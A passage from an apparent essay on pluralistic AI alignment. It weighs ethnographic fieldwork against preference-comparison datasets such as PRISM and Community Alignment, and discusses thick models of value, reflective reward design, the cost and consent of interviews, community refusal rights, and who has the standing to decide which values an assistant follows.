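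In four workshops of about three hours each, the participants identified the values at stake and sketched better tools. One sketch was a world map showing which countries an answer drew on, with a compass for changing the focus. Other participants wanted to limit their use of the model, which Arzberger and colleagues treat as a legitimate response to misalignment. A company that measured only how people rated answers would miss those who had decided not to ask the model.

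Nobody built the proposed tools or changed a model, and the participants came from the researchers' own academic networks. The study shows that users can describe failures in useful detail, but not that their repairs would last beyond one conversation or suit other users.

### Comparisons with more context

Developers can recover some of the missing information with methods close to pairwise comparison. PRISM links each person's scores to their background and to a short statement of how they think an AI should behave. The scores show roughly how strong a preference is, though people do not always give the same score twice, and the statements include a few conditions. But a general statement does not show why someone preferred a particular answer.

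*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of cases. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so developers can see where annotators disagree. Many annotators also took part in several conversations, which helps distinguish people who are torn from people who disagree with each other.

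The dataset's answers are also an improvement. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that preferences varied widely between traditional and secular answers, and between answers that stressed security and ones that stressed self-expression. They then tested 21 language models, whose English answers were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression. On average, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked each model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

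Models trained or prompted with these more varied sets learned all four kinds of preference better. The improvement took little effort and no fieldwork. The researchers took the two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and did not mention them in the prompt. A fieldworker might still be needed to notice an option that neither a global survey nor a language model would produce, such as leaving a half-asked question alone for the evening.

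PRISM and Community Alignment therefore recover some information about who holds a value, how strongly and why. Neither shows how people act outside the task, or what an act would mean to their family.

### Adding structure to written values

Annotators' explanations are still plain text, which a model can interpret in several ways. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. Adding another principle may settle this case but cause problems in others.

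Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which would limit what counts as a value and record how values relate to each other. A developer might exclude aims, such as acquiring wealth, that are only a means to something else. Other models would require that a community actually follows a norm, that a value has proved useful from many points of view, or that a new value corrects a fault in an old one. They compare this structure to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say.

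For the annotator who chose Reply B, plain text might contain only "respect the family's wishes". A thicker record could contain:

- the purpose: the father keeps his place in the family
- a condition: somebody is there to look after him
- an exception: he asks outright
- an open question: what to do if he half asks.

This record would give a model a basis for treating a man living alone differently. But its structure also introduces assumptions. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from social pressure, which Mrs. Kim's account suggests could be hard. Her idea of a good family included how the family looked to others, so a filter designed to remove social pressure might discard part of that idea.

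Of the few implementations that Edelman and colleagues can point to, their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, the method behind the values cards.

### The missing comparison

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) came closest to comparing a richer method with a thinner one. The researchers asked 21 people whether a simple computer agent was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples among orchards that belonged to others. A chatbot then guessed which features had influenced each person's judgement, suggested other features and asked whether they mattered. Nine more people did a similar exercise with dilemmas from the Moral Machine.

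A language model used each conversation to predict how that person would label new scenes. It was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective questions. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an earlier paper on the system, explains that both versions drew on the same sessions. The simpler version used only what people had said before they reflected, so the more accurate one also took more of their time. The study involved no fieldwork, and it measured how well the model predicted labels, not how an agent trained on them would behave.

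No study has shown that spending money on ethnographic input produces a better-behaved model than spending the same amount on preference comparisons. None of these trials tested the two against each other, so they don't show that comparisons would do better either.

A fair test would split a budget equally between collecting interviews and field records and collecting preference choices, then train a copy of the same model on each. People from the communities concerned would use both models without knowing which was which. The hardest part would be choosing the measure of success. If participants only picked the answer they preferred, the test would favour the model trained on such choices. Researchers would also need to find out what happened after people took the advice, which would itself require interviews or fieldwork.

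### Cost, consent and refusal

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. At the prices Lambert gives, $60 would buy between six and 60 comparisons. If a year of fieldwork cost $80,000, a company could instead buy at least 8,000 comparisons and have them much sooner.

The difference is less severe if a company uses one field record many times, for instance to decide which options its comparisons should include. Shorter interviews may also be enough. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the simulations still matched 67.1% of survey answers, keeping about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics. But matching survey answers is an easy test, and deleting that much of a transcript could easily remove a detail like the half-asked question in the kitchen.

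Richer records are also harder to anonymise than clicks. Park and colleagues spent more than six months working on consent with their university's ethics board. They replaced participants' names, limited the data to academic research and promised to honour removal requests for 25 years. They warned participants that future models might infer more from the transcripts than current ones can. Three of the researchers later founded a company that simulates human behaviour, although Stanford holds the data and the consent terms prohibit commercial use.

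Even careful consent covers only the person speaking. The annotator may agree to share a story that includes her uncle, who never agreed to appear in it. *InterviewSim* (2026) avoids the cost of new interviews by simulating real people from interviews already in the public domain. Many of those people presumably did not expect anyone to build a model of them.

A community may object even when some of its members agree. *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) describes an AI system that uses grammars written by field linguists and lets authors and communities ask for a grammar to be removed. Removal is practical when a system looks documents up as it works, but it is much harder to remove their influence from a model already trained on them. Relying on requests also puts the burden on people who may never learn that the system exists.

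Alternatively, the community can run the project from the start. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a community-run platform for documenting the Hula language of Papua New Guinea, and cites evidence from the Pacific that community-led work can produce larger and better datasets than visiting linguists do. Developers may therefore lose less data than they fear by giving communities a right to refuse. Someone still has to decide who can refuse for a community, and the eldest uncle and the daughter might disagree.

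### Who decides what an AI should follow

A description of what people value does not establish that an AI should act on those values. An accurate ethnography of a slaveholding town, for example, would describe values that nobody should want an AI to serve. Similarly, a company with a perfect record of how one community treats dying patients would still have to decide whether its assistant should help families hide a diagnosis.

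Preference data has the same problem, since a majority of clicks also shows only what some people chose. A developer who rejects field records for this reason still has to justify following annotators' choices. The practical question is who has the standing to turn either kind of evidence into a rule.

One reply is that the people affected should make the rule themselves, either by negotiating, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, or through a representative panel, as in Coyne's scheme. This gives the rule some authority even among people who dislike it. But panels have insiders and outsiders too. A Pakistani participant in the image study said that officials and ambassadors would want the best images of the country, while the workshop group wanted images with stray cats and electricity poles.

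Edelman and colleagues draw on another tradition, in which a rule is legitimate if people can justify it to each other with reasons nobody could reasonably reject. This standard can rule out slavery however many people accept it, because the enslaved have an obvious reason to object. It is less decisive about the father, since relatives who fear the news will harm him and doctors who think he has a right to it both have serious reasons.

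They also suggest judging a change in values from the point of view of the people who hold them. The annotator's family might agree that silence protects a patient's place in the household, then recognise that it stops doing so once he lies awake guessing. An outsider could propose that change without claiming to know better than the family what matters. However, a developer or language model writing the proposal may make its own preferred value look like the natural improvement.

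A company could also have the assistant explain the considerations and leave the decision to the daughter. That is often sensible, but it lets whoever is typing decide. The father, who has the most at stake, is not in the conversation, whereas a fieldworker would at least have met him.
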